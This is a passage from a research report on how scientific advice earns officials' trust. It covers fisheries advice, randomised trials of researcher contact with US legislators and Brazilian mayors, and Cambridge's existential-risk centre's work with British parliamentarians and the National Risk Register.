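Governments may keep asking ICES for advice mainly because their way of setting catch limits requires it, rather than because they trust it. Sundqvist and Linke describe a system that other scholars have called the "TAC machine", after the total allowable catch (TAC), the limit that ministers set for each stock. ICES supplies a figure in tonnes, ministers set the limit in the same unit, and each European Union country gets a share based on its historic catches. Ministers need a starting number that did not come from a rival, even if they have only moderate confidence in the science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, delivers long reports to negotiators who have no set decision in which to use them.

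### Formal agreements and researchers inside councils

Two newer studies look at sustained contact in public health. In *Enablers and barriers for policymaker engagement in health research*, Guerrero-Torres, Ismail and colleagues (2025) examined what officials think helps them take part in research or stops them. They screened 5,384 titles and abstracts, kept 30 studies, and counted how often these mentioned each factor.

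Formal partnerships and agreements were the most common help, with 18 mentions, and clear goals and roles had 16. The most common obstacles were a lack of infrastructure, rules, money or channels of communication (22 mentions) and researchers not understanding policymaking (21). Mutual trust and respect had 10 mentions as a help, while mistrust had only three as an obstacle. Turnover in government had nine mentions as an obstacle. New staff may bring different priorities and have to rebuild relationships.

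Guerrero-Torres and colleagues conclude that officials emphasise organisations over individuals. The most-mentioned factors fit that conclusion, but individual factors were mentioned more often overall than organisational ones (133 times against 92), partly because the researchers divided them into more categories. The number of mentions also does not show which factor matters most, and the team did not grade the quality of the 30 studies. The low figure for mistrust is especially hard to interpret because the review covered only officials who were already working with researchers.

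Some of the most useful contact in the review was informal. One official often phoned a researcher to ask about other people's claims, and the answer might be just "Be careful". A formal agreement is unlikely to list such calls as a service, but it can keep the researcher in post and available to take them.

Embedding a researcher in a government office makes such conversations easier. In *The role of embedded public health researchers in local government* (2026), Dowling, Barnes and colleagues studied their own work as five embedded researchers in two English local government settings. Between April 2023 and January 2024 they wrote reflections and interviewed one another, each paired with someone from the other setting.

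They found they had all used four strategies: adapting their language to the people they worked with, linking council staff to outside experts, being visible and easy to reach, and making time for staff to reflect. One early sign of success was that colleagues asked them for advice directly instead of through a manager. In one case, a researcher and a public health specialist examined a long survey on child development that few parents completed. The specialist decided it was not fit for purpose and spent the money on other ways of gathering the evidence.

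This is a real decision, but only the researchers' account of it is available, and the council staff might have described it differently. The researchers also report some censorship, and say that colleagues ignored some evidence because it challenged established habits. Embedding conflicts with the ICES model here, because a researcher who feels part of the team hears about decisions early but may find it harder to tell the team that it is wrong.

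These studies all record what participants believe builds trust or helps people work together. None measures whether a strategy changes decisions. That would require comparing officials who had the contact with similar officials who did not, as some researchers have done in experiments with legislators.

### What carries over to rare disasters

Governments ask for fisheries advice every year, and new catches and surveys soon show whether a stock is doing roughly what the scientists expected. Advice on catastrophic risk lacks both advantages. Catch and survey data are an imperfect check, as the revised view of mackerel shows, but an adviser on engineered pandemics may go a whole career without a comparable one.

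The strategies that work best let officials judge how researchers produced the advice. They are independent review, declared interests, documented methods and a plain statement of what nobody knows. Where the details are secret, reviewers with security clearance could replace public scrutiny, though officials would then have fewer critics to rely on. Good procedure does not always settle disagreements, since the two groups that estimated the risk from altered influenza viruses could both have documented every step and still disagreed enormously.

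Academics and officials can stay in regular contact if someone creates a reason for it, such as a scheduled update of a national risk register or work on ordinary disease outbreaks. But officials may extend the trust earned on questions they can check to questions they can't, and the results of the forecasting tournament give little support for doing so.

Publicising successes works badly when a danger that was prevented looks the same as one that never existed. Trust repair is also of limited use, because it can't begin until somebody notices the mistake.

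Giving clients only the advice they requested would rule out most early warnings. ICES partly avoids this problem because it may raise important marine matters with the authorities on its own initiative. A government could give its advisers on catastrophic risk the same standing permission, so that an unexpected warning would not look like overstepping.

Neutrality is also harder, because few governments have said how much risk of a catastrophe they will accept. Under its principles, when a client's goals or tolerance for risk are unclear, ICES says so and, where possible, sets out options and their consequences, as an honest broker would. Advisers on catastrophic risk could do the same.

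Governments could also borrow a practice from Britain, which publishes a yearly comparison of its negotiated catch limits with ICES's advice. Its 2026 deal with the European Union covered more than 70 catch limits and exceeded the headline advice for 18 stocks, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). The comparison is difficult because the areas that governments manage rarely match the stocks that scientists assess, and the UK government's *Assessing the sustainability of fishing catch limits for 2026* calls it "potentially open to interpretation". A similar yearly list for catastrophic risk would show which recommendations ministers had turned down, without anyone having to wait for a disaster, though it would not show whether the advisers were right.

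## Randomised trials of contact between researchers and legislators

Interviews like those on fisheries advice can't show whether contact with researchers changes what officials do, because officials who often meet researchers may already have valued research. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which officials get the contact, so any later difference between the two groups that is too large to be luck must come from the contact or from something that came with it. Researchers have run such trials with members of the US Congress, American state legislators and Brazilian mayors, on child welfare, Covid-19 and tax collection.

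### The trial in the 116th Congress

In 2019 a team led from Penn State University began what it believes was the first experiment of this kind in Congress. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) describes this test of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which connects researchers with congressional offices working on children and families. The team randomly assigned 96 offices and, separately, 226 researchers to the programme or to a control group. All had agreed to join the study, so the results may not hold for offices that would have refused a meeting.

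The programme had seven steps:

1. Its staff asked each office about its goals for the session.
2. They recruited researchers with relevant expertise.
3. They trained these researchers in how Congress works, how to deal with its staff and how to avoid lobbying.
4. They went back to the offices to ask what they needed in the near future.
5. Small teams of researchers met congressional staff, with someone from the programme in the room.
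6. Programme staff and researchers then agreed on next steps and on who would follow up with each office.
7. Researchers answered further requests, which could be for a summary of studies, a briefing, testimony, or comments on the text of a bill.

Control offices received links to publicly available research, and control researchers received a standard set of training materials. The groups therefore differed mostly in the personal attention they received. The team's funding proposal, published with notes as *Impact and Optimization of the Research-to-Policy Model* (Crowley, Supplee and colleagues, 2023), explains the theory that policymakers "read people" rather than reports, so research will reach them through relationships they trust.

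The team measured the effect on offices in two ways. Coders read the bills that members introduced in the six months before and the six months after the programme started in April 2019. Among the bills on children and families, they marked any that used research language, for example by citing a finding or calling for a study. The team also surveyed staff on how much they valued research for understanding a problem, making a decision and defending a position. Long, Green and colleagues, in *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers’ use of research evidence*, give the number of staff surveyed as 80.

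### Ten or eleven more offices

The main result is that 23.3% more offices in the programme than in the control group introduced a bill with research language. This figure refers to offices, although people often repeat it as a count of bills. Members in the trial introduced 2,029 measures in those six months, of which 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of those 405 used research language. Crowley and colleagues do not report how many of the 108 came from each group, so the result can't be converted into a number of extra bills.

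The percentages in the paper fit a total of 92 offices, of which 60 introduced at least one family bill with research language. If each group had 46 offices, a gap of 23.3 percentage points means that about 35 offices in the programme and 25 controls introduced such a bill. A simple 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 4 to 42 points. The programme probably had some effect, but its size could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

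The 23.3% might instead be a relative increase, which would mean about 33 offices against 27. But a gap of six offices could easily be due to chance, and Crowley and Scott call the difference statistically significant in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology), so the first reading, with its larger gap, seems more likely. A news story in Inverse gave a third version, that 23% of the programme's offices introduced such bills. That can't be right, because it would require more offices in the control group than there were.

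Offices in the programme were no more likely than the others to introduce family bills, and the groups had not differed in the six months before the trial. So the researchers seem to have changed how offices wrote bills they would have written anyway.

In the survey, staff in the programme's offices valued research for understanding problems 7% more highly than control staff did (p = 0.04, meaning a difference this large would occur about 4% of the time if the programme had no effect). There was no clear difference in how much the two groups valued research for making decisions or defending positions. These survey answers are weaker evidence than the bills, because staff who have just had free help from researchers may feel they should speak well of research.

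The programme affected researchers partly by preventing a decline. In the control group, researchers' contact with policymakers fell over the period, as did their knowledge of the lobbying rules and their belief that such contact improves their own research. Among researchers in the programme, that knowledge and belief increased, and contact stayed roughly the same. Many of them were worried at the start about how the federal government was using science.

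### What the observers saw

Shannon Guillot-Wright and Kathryn Oliver belonged to the wider project and co-authored the trial paper, but had no part in running the programme. For *Improving the Influence of Evidence in Policy Creation*, they interviewed 17 congressional staff, 23 researchers and five programme employees, and observed 24 meetings between researchers and staff.

No lasting relationships were found between researchers and congressional offices. Contact was usually short and tied to a single meeting. The programme's own employees had arranged the meetings, sat in on them and sent the follow-up material, so they were the people congressional staff got to know. One researcher felt connected to the programme's team but was not confident about sending anything directly to staffers. Another wondered whether the work "just sort of disappears into the ether of the Hill".

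The meetings were less orderly than the seven steps suggest. Some staffers found the number of visitors overwhelming, and some could not tell the programme from the Congressional Research Service, which already does research for members. Most researchers did not watch the recorded training that replaced the live sessions. Both sides still generally liked the meetings, and staffers described the programme's employees as "genuine" and "persistent".

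Guillot-Wright and Oliver also concluded that staff attitudes to evidence had not changed, which seems to conflict with the 7% rise in the survey. Interviews with 17 people could easily miss a change that small, or staff may have just been polite in their survey answers.

This makes trust between researchers and legislators an unlikely explanation for the main result. If trust was involved, it was probably trust in the broker. A single reliable contact may suit a busy office better than dozens of researchers, and the broker can stay when a researcher loses interest. But the office then relies on the broker to choose which researchers it hears from.

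### What else could have changed the bills

Offices in the programme received a conversation about their goals, research chosen to fit those goals, access to specialists and sometimes help with drafting. The drafting help makes it especially hard to draw conclusions about trust. If a researcher suggests a sentence about evidence and a staffer pastes it into a bill, the coders will count it, even if the staffer's opinion of researchers hasn't changed. Crowley and colleagues report no measure of how far staff trusted the researchers, so their trial can't separate the effect of trust from the effects of information, access or free labour.

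Research language also does not make a bill good. A bill that calls for a study counts as using research even if nobody consulted research to write it. The trial measured only as far as a change in wording, the third step on the path from a meeting to a smaller risk. It did not measure whether the bills became law, whether the laws were better, or whether fewer children came to harm.

Crowley and Scott point out that, over 30 years, federal bills on behavioural health that cited scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law as those that did not. This correlation may arise because experienced sponsors with large staffs are better at both citing evidence and passing bills, and adding a citation to a bill that would otherwise fail would probably not get it passed.

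The proposal included a second trial, to test an improved programme with a template for writing evidence into law. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up work, which concentrated on getting researchers to respond to requests from Congress. It consisted of 23 small experiments and four focus groups. Reminding researchers of the benefits of taking part did not increase participation, and they disliked digital badges. Focus group participants were more positive about an award they could list on a CV.

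*Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* (Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Texas team adapted the programme for its state legislature. *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators* (Menendez, Roebuck and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the training there. The 59 researchers rated their own knowledge of policy at 24.8 out of 35 before the training and 30.3 after. The evaluation had no control group, and neither it nor the 23 experiments measured what legislators did, so they don't replicate the result from Congress.

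### Seventy-five emails

A larger trial by some of the same researchers tested contact that involved much less of a relationship. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,034 American state legislators on health committees to receive emailed fact sheets and 1,016 to receive nothing. They made the first group three times as large because they thought it wrong to withhold information from more people than necessary during a pandemic.

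Between the spring of 2020 and March 2021, legislators in the first group and their staff received up to 75 emails, or one or two a week. Each was sent in a researcher's name, with a link to a fact sheet of a page or two and an offer to answer questions. The topics ranged from masks to the pandemic's effects on drug use and violence. Staff of the programme in Congress helped choose the topics by passing on subjects that several offices had asked about.

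The team then searched the legislators' social media posts about Covid-19 for roughly 200 research phrases. Legislators who had been sent the emails posted 24% more messages containing these phrases than the controls (95% confidence interval 4% to 48%). The absolute difference was tiny, at less than a quarter of a message per legislator. Over 16 months, the emailed legislators averaged 1.59 such messages and the controls averaged 1.36. About 70% of all the legislators posted none.

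The language of the posts also changed. Posts that mentioned data or analysis rose by 67%, and those that used concepts such as risk factors rose by 28%. Posts about producing or sharing new research fell by 69% (the abstract gives 31%, apparently from a misreading of a ratio of 0.31). Perhaps legislators who kept receiving research saw less need for more of it.

Nobody checked whether the social media posts were accurate. A legislator who has read dozens of fact sheets can write similar posts whether they understood the material or just picked up the vocabulary.

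Personal relationships can explain very little of this effect. Each mailing led on average to about two exchanges, such as a meeting or an answered question. Seventy-five mailings would therefore produce about 150 exchanges among more than 3,000 legislators, or one for every 20, so almost all of the group received only the emails. But the control group got no emails, so the trial can't show whether an anonymous newsletter would have worked as well as emails with researchers' names and offers of help.

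### Brazilian mayors and a reminder letter

Posting on social media takes little effort, so a stricter test is whether officials adopt a policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran such a test at a convention for newly elected mayors in Brazil in late 2016. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on research about tax reminder letters. Studies in several countries had found that the letters get more people to pay on time. In Peru, reminders raised compliance by 10%, and letters that also said most people pay on time raised it by 20%.

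About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. When surveyors telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing who had been invited, 32% of the control group were using reminders. Attending raised this by about 10 percentage points. If the invitation had no effect on mayors who didn't attend, it raised the use of reminders by about four points overall (38% of 10 points), or one extra municipality for every 25 or so invitations.

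In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, the results of a study on early childhood programmes in exchange for tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average, the officials gave up tickets worth about 36 dollars. They gave up more for large studies than for small ones, and large studies also changed their beliefs more. About a quarter of the officials did not change their beliefs at all.

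This is good evidence that some politicians lack information and will use it if someone gives it to them. The mayors did not need a long relationship with an economist first, but trust was still present, in organisations rather than in a person. The invitation came from a confederation to which thousands of Brazilian municipalities belong, and the session carried the names of Columbia and Harvard. A mayor who trusted the confederation could rely on the presenter without knowing her.

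Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that recommending the letters without presenting evidence might have worked equally well. If so, the session succeeded because the mayors trusted its source. A trial could settle this by giving some mayors only the recommendation and others the session's evidence from an unknown sender.

### When cities ignore their own results

Officials in some American cities already had both the information and a working relationship with the researchers. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began in the British government, helped these cities test small changes to letters and emails, for instance to get people to pay fines or apply to join the police. City staff helped design each test, and the consultants presented the results to them. For *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) asked the departments behind 73 of these tests,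 in 30 cities, whether they had kept using the new wording.

Cities had adopted the change tested in only 20 of the 73 trials (27%). Stronger evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had a statistically significant positive effect and 25% of those that had seemed to make things worse. Staff had not simply forgotten the results, since they were right in 14 of the 15 cases where they said they remembered them.

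Adoption depended most on whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the test. Cities adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases (67%) where they had, but adopted an entirely new message in only 6 of 52 (12%). Changing a sentence in an existing letter is easy, but someone has to send a new letter every month, and usually nobody did. Academics and other forecasters had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55.

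The relationship with the researchers may have helped a little. Cities adopted 33% of the changes when a staff member who had worked on the test was still there, and 19% when all those staff had left. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance. The larger gap, between new and existing messages, could have another cause, such as officials caring more about the letters they already sent, because nobody randomly decided which messages would be new. But that gap also appears when DellaVigna and colleagues compare tests within the same city, and the cost of paper doesn't explain it, because emails show a similar pattern.

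City employees told the researchers that it would help most if leaders made adoption a priority. They ranked stronger evidence near the bottom. The researchers estimated that the cities got about a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting every change that worked.

### Information, relationships and routine

The three randomised trials offered very different amounts of contact and measured very different things, so their results can't be ranked by size:

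| Trial | What officials received | What the researchers measured | With contact | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley and colleagues | Meetings, tailored research and help with bills | Offices that introduced a family bill with research language | About 77% | About 54% |
| Scott and colleagues | Up to 75 emailed fact sheets | Covid-19 posts with research language, per legislator | 1.59 | 1.36 |
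| Hjort and colleagues | One 45-minute session | Municipalities that sent tax reminders | About 42% | 32% |

*The figures for Congress assume equal groups. The 42% for Brazil is the control group's rate plus the estimated effect of attending.*

Information seems to be enough when the action is cheap, uncontroversial and within one person's power. A Brazilian mayor, for example, can order a reminder letter without persuading a parliament. Scott and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which legislators who received a short, neutral technical briefing on a bill were 60% more likely to support it, which suggests that a long relationship is not always necessary.

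The evidence that relationships matter is weaker than people who advise governments tend to think. The programme in Congress was based on the theory that they do. It probably changed some bills, but the observers found that the intended relationships hardly formed. This doesn't show that relationships are useless, because a few meetings over several months are a poor test of the kind of trust that took years to build in fisheries advice. No trial has yet compared a long relationship with a short one that supplied the same information.

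Office routine has the most consistent support. In each case, officials took up advice most readily where it changed something they were already doing. The programme in Congress worked with offices that were already writing family bills, and added research language to those bills. The emails had no detectable effect on whether a state legislator posted any research language, but among legislators who posted some, those who were sent the emails posted more. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, the session seemed more persuasive to municipalities that had already been sending some kind of reminder, though they note that another model could also explain this.

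### Why children's policy may be a poor guide

The team that ran the trial in Congress chose child maltreatment as its subject partly because both parties care about it. In a Penn State article about the trial, Crowley says that people want to use science whatever their party. Members of both parties may well want to, but The Journalist's Resource, summarising an analysis of policy documents from 1995 to 2021, reports very little overlap between the studies that Democrats and Republicans cite in congressional committees and think tanks. A researcher whom every office welcomes to discuss foster care may not be as widely welcome to discuss the regulation of AI companies.

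Child welfare is also a busy area of law. In six months, 92% of the offices in the trial introduced at least one bill on children or families, so researchers had plenty of drafts to improve. Few legislators write bills about engineered pandemics or nuclear winter, so a researcher on those subjects often has to persuade an office to start something new. The cities were bad at starting something new, even when they had tested the idea themselves.

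The programme also began by asking staff what they wanted. Staff will often not ask for anything on catastrophic risk, because it is not among their existing concerns. A broker who raises a danger they did not ask about is running a different programme from the one Crowley and colleagues tested.

Counting research language in bills would be an even worse measure of success on catastrophic risk than on child welfare, because researchers on child welfare can run trials of what they recommend and researchers on human extinction cannot. A bill that quoted a careless estimate of the chance of extinction would score as well as one that quoted a careful estimate, and better than one that sensibly quoted none.

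Contact could be more effective when the subject is a catastrophic risk, because legislators who have never thought about a danger may have fewer fixed opinions about it, and a single briefing could supply most of what they know. The email trial is the closest of these studies to catastrophic risk because it took place during a pandemic, but by then the disaster had arrived and people already wanted information. Scott and colleagues warn against applying their results to other periods or subjects.

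### A trial for catastrophic risk

A useful trial would have to separate trust from the information and access that usually come with it. Pandemic preparedness would be a suitable subject, since American states run public health services and their legislators vote on the budgets. The researchers could divide legislators' offices at random into four groups:

- The first gets nothing beyond what is public.
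- The second gets a series of written assessments from a researcher it has never met.
- The third gets the same assessments and one meeting with the researcher.
- The fourth gets the same assessments and meeting, after a year of regular contact with that researcher about ordinary outbreaks such as flu and measles.

The second and third groups would also need written versions of whatever the fourth learned about ordinary outbreaks, or the fourth would know more. None of the researchers should help draft bills. Comparing the first and second groups would then show the effect of information, comparing the second and third would show the effect of access, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of a relationship. Before the assessments arrived, the team would ask staff how far they would rely on the researcher's judgement without seeing the analysis. If long contact changed what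 offices did but not their answers, trust would be a doubtful explanation for the change.

The trial should also test whether contact creates too much trust. The assessments could include two real claims, one with strong evidence and one with weak evidence, and describe both honestly in the full text. Offices that trust the researcher for good reasons should act more on the well-supported claim. If a year of friendly contact makes them act equally on both, it has made them easier to persuade but not better informed.

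Choosing what to measure is harder, because rarer outcomes require larger trials. Suppose that 10% of offices would normally take some visible step, such as asking about laboratory safety at a hearing or proposing money for disease surveillance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, the trial would need about 200 offices in each group. Four groups would require about 800 offices, more than the 535 voting members of Congress but far fewer than the 4,050 state legislators in the email trial. If the team counted only new laws, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% of offices would require over 1,100 offices in each group. Legislators also talk to one another and share staff, which spreads the effect to the control group. The team could avoid this by assigning whole legislatures to groups, but there are only 50 states.

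Independent specialists who did not know which group an office was in would have to judge whether its questions and proposals were sound. The contact itself need not be very expensive. It cost about $1,600 per office in a pilot of the programme in Congress, according to Scott and colleagues' 2024 paper. At that price, contact with 200 offices would cost about $320,000, though a full year of it would presumably cost more.

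## Cambridge's existential risk researchers and the British government

Nobody has yet run a trial like that, but one group of academics has spent years trying to win officials' trust and has published its methods. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge in 2012. Rees was already a policymaker himself, as a member of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament.

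### A guide to gaining influence

In 2021 the centre published a guide to working with governments, *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes. Their evidence came almost entirely from colleagues: survey replies from nine of the centre's experts, interviews with six, and a two-hour focus group of 26. They also spent half an hour each with a knowledge broker and a policymaker affiliated to the centre. They planned to ask these two "What made you trust this academic?", but the guide does not give the answers. Like the first study of fisheries advice, the guide therefore records what researchers think works, but it lacks the check with clients that came later in the fisheries case.

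The guide sets out six cases:

- written evidence on artificial intelligence for the House of Lords
- a bill to protect future generations
- advice to international organisations on foresight, meaning systematic ways of thinking about possible futures
- a new group of parliamentarians
- expert advice to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government
- workshops around the Biological Weapons Convention.

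Rios Rojas and her co-authors present all six as successes. A reader can't tell which steps led to those successes, because researchers whose approach failed may have taken the same steps.

They briefly advise researchers to check that officials have understood a probability, and to say clearly when it is an estimate, so that nobody takes it for the result of quantitative analysis. This is good advice, but an official who hears that a figure is "an estimate" still doesn't know whether it could be wrong by a factor of two or, like the influenza estimates, by a factor of millions. A range and the main assumptions would be more useful. The guide also notes that people outside academia often like quantitative data, so researchers have a reason to offer a number even when the evidence hardly supports one.

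Some of the other tips are closer to campaigning. The guide advises researchers to show politicians that a recommendation will not lose them votes, consider whether their writing stirs emotion, and follow a script when advising the Cabinet Office. It also recommends that the centre work out where "providing information" ends and "advocacy" begins, so the centre's staff had apparently not settled this. In its submission to the national assessment of university research, the centre credited its "research and lobbying activity" with making governments pay more attention to existential risk.

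That assessment rewards universities for effects outside academia, which gives the centre a reason to claim such effects. But the guide tells researchers to ask what would have happened without their work. It also proposes adding a column for the final outcome to the centre's spreadsheet of policy work, which suggests that staff had not been recording outcomes systematically.

### Two kinds of broker

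The guide recommends that researchers send brokers a summary of their work before finishing it, so that the brokers can match it to an upcoming decision. One broker is Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, whose policy fellowships bring officials to meet academics. According to Kliampa (2021), the centre gave a short presentation to the focus group and co-hosted the guide's launch. A speaker from UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, also recommended using brokers in Latin America, where advice designed for European parliaments is poorly suited to presidential systems.

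Alpenglow, later renamed the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was a specialist broker. It published a newsletter of openings in the British government, made introductions, and trained researchers before they met the Cabinet Office. It also campaigned for better preparation against extreme risks. A specialist like Alpenglow knows which official is rewriting which document that month, but officials who rely on it should remember that it has already decided the subject deserves more attention. A university broker that works across every subject has less reason to favour these researchers, so its introductions are probably better evidence of their quality.

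### The group for future generations

An all-party parliamentary group is a club of members of both Houses who share an interest. Parliament recognises such groups but gives them no powers or money. Three Cambridge students, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, had the idea for this one after comparing how different countries represent people not yet born. They belonged to a student society that CSER had supported. They chose this model because it offered direct access to politicians and independence from the government. At the launch in January 2018 the group had 18 members, including Rees, and students ran its office.

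The APPG for Future Generations had paid staff from March 2019. They included Sam Hilton, a former civil servant, and Caroline Baylon, who came from defence research and think tanks. Both were also research affiliates at CSER. They organised events, briefed members and drafted articles, letters and speaking notes. Membership grew from 23 when the paid staff started to 108 by June 2021 (Brian and Hilton, 2021, *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*). The group's work in the 13 months to June 2021 cost about £63,500, which came from charitable funds concerned with the long-term future.

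The group called itself impartial and said it was not a lobby, although its staff spent about 35% of their time on campaigns. The staff counted how often parliamentarians said "future generations" and found the phrase 3.6 times as common as in 2013. They had written some of the speeches themselves, so the count partly measures their drafting help, as in the trial in Congress. Brian and Hilton acknowledge that their briefings account for part of the rise.

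The main campaign was for the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, which the group's co-chair, Lord Bird, founder of the Big Issue magazine, introduced in the Lords. The bill would have made the government assess how changes in policy, tax and spending affected future generations, and created a commissioner to defend their interests. According to the centre's introduction to *Future Generations Bill is “the start of a movement”* (Geraghty, 2020), the bill drew on CSER research, including a paper on representing future generations in British policymaking.

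In March 2020 the government said it could not support the bill "as it stands". The group's staff helped redraft it for a Parliament with a large Conservative majority, and introduced the campaign's manager to a Conservative MP, Simon Fell, who took up a version in the Commons. Bird's new draft came first in the Lords ballot that decides which members' bills get time for debate. Only three peers spoke against it, and it had reached the committee stage by October 2021, but it did not become law. The Attorney General's office had told the campaigners that existing arrangements were enough, and few bills of this kind pass without the government's support.

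The centre claimed to have inspired the campaign. It supplied research and people, but Bird's office led the work, and Wales already had a commissioner for future generations whom campaigners could cite. Some version of the bill would probably have appeared without the centre.

The group nearly disappeared. By early 2024 Baylon was its only employee, and when she left to look after her family, the group could not afford to replace her. It came off Parliament's register that March. It registered again and resumed events in November 2025. Its large inquiry into long-term policymaking, which had heard from former heads of the civil service, remained unpublished.

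### Marking its own work

Brian and Hilton claimed credit for two policy changes in the year to June 2021. The British government promised to review how it assesses national risks, after the group's staff had written a paper on the subject. The Scottish National Party, which governs Scotland, promised in its manifesto to make public bodies consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A Scottish MP in the group had proposed the policy to her party with the staff's help.

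Hilton, posting as weeatquince (2025), revisited these claims four years later in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* and lowered several of the estimates. "Share of the work" means the group's share of all the outside effort behind a change, and the last column gives the chance that the change would not have happened without the group.

| Change | Estimated in | Importance | Share of the work | Chance it needed the group |
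|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of risk assessment | 2021 | High | 85% | 67% |
| The same, with the Lords inquiry | 2025 | Medium | 50% | 67% |
| Scottish promise | 2021 | Medium | 95% | 95% |
| Scottish promise | 2025 | Low | 45% | 95% |

Campaigners rarely publish revisions like this, and doing so makes Hilton more credible. The figures in the last column still look too high. Hilton halved the group's share of the Scottish work because other organisations had kept up the pressure, but one of those organisations might also have won the original promise itself. Scotland still had no commissioner by December 2025, and Hilton thought a bill to create one was unlikely to pass before the 2026 election.

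The evidence on the risk review is better. Cabinet Office staff emailed in November 2020 to say that a review of their methods was coming, the government publicly promised it in March 2021, and the deputy national security adviser wrote to thank Hilton for contributing. Officials had evidently read the work and valued it. But Brian and Hilton were suspicious of how easily they had succeeded. Before writing the paper, they would have put the chance of a review happening without it below 10%. Afterwards they put it at about a third, because officials might already have been planning one.

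### Workshops on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which followed Nixon's 1969 decision, still has no inspectors, and its members meet regularly to discuss how to make it work better. The guide describes how academics can contribute to these talks. They first find a weakness in the negotiations and ask someone who knows the process what governments could realistically agree to. They then talk privately with the people involved, to learn what they expect and to build trust, before holding a workshop.

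At the workshop each participant speaks for five minutes under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. A diplomat can therefore admit to a problem without committing a government to a position. Equal time presumably stops the academics from turning the event into a lecture. Afterwards the academics write up the discussion in different versions for different readers and submit it to the treaty's officials for circulation. As an example of good timing, the guide describes an expert who offers advice around July because the treaty's members meet in December.

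This is the only one of the six cases that lists building trust as a step. Doing this first makes sense, because people who have already talked privately are more likely to speak frankly in a meeting. The centre's list of achievements includes a report on what civil society contributes to the convention. But Rios Rojas and her co-authors name no decision that changed because of the workshops, so the case reaches only the first step between holding a meeting and reducing a risk. Without the workshops, the treaty's members would probably have made the same decisions with less discussion beforehand.

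### The Lords inquiry

In 2020 Rees asked a committee of peers to set up a one-year inquiry into how Britain prepares for disasters. According to Parliament's transcript, he began with a mistake in the government's 2017 National Risk Register, the public list of dangers facing the country, which had said that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people. Rees argued that a disaster can be unfamiliar without being improbable. He said that if the government multiplied the probability of such disasters by the damage they would do, as an insurer does to set a premium, it would find it worth spending billions or tens of billions of pounds. He called current spending "peanuts" by comparison.

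People could follow this argument without accepting a theory about the far future. Rees also readily agreed when Earl Howe, a minister, suggested leaving Covid-19 itself to other inquiries. The Lords took up the proposal and appointed the committee that October.

The APPG for Future Generations claimed the inquiry as its first real success, achieved with Rees and 16 other members. It thought nobody else would have investigated the subject, because attention was on pandemics alone. Parliament's records confirm that Rees proposed the inquiry, and since peers choose only a few a year, it probably would not have existed without him. The records don't show how much the group's staff contributed. Rees had been writing about these dangers for nearly two decades, and he told the committee that 21 peers were already interested. After Covid-19, someone was also certain to examine Britain's preparations,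 and committees of MPs and the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, both did.

A House of Lords committee heard 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions for *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), which concluded that the government's risk assessment was too secretive and had "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks". One witness, Piers Millett of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea that a disease could still infect tens of millions of people and kill millions. The committee wanted the government to look five years ahead instead of two, add a 15-year assessment for slow-moving and unlikely dangers, and publish its classified assessment except where that would directly endanger national security.

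CSER correctly said that the peers had cited its evidence and that several of their recommendations had appeared in its recent reports. But three of the committee's 12 members had declared links to the centre. Rees was involved in its research, and Lord Browne and Lord Triesman were visiting researchers there. They followed the rules by declaring these links, and the other nine members could have objected. Still, the committee's agreement with the centre is weaker evidence than agreement from a panel without such links. The most useful support for a longer outlook came from the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, who said, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

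### What changed in the National Risk Register

In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022), the UK government agreed with "the spirit" of the peers' report. It then made several of the changes they had asked for, at least in part. The *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) described itself as "more transparent than ever before". Professional Security reported that the time horizon had grown from two years to five, but only for risks that nobody causes on purpose. The 2025 edition had sections on chronic risks and on how outside experts challenge the assessments.

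Extending the horizon from two years to five hardly changes the ranking of rare disasters whose yearly chances are steady, because all their chances rise by about two and a half times. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year, for example, has about a 2% chance over two years and a 4.9% chance over five. The longer horizon matters more for growing dangers, such as the misuse of a new technology, because a two-year outlook can miss most of the growth.

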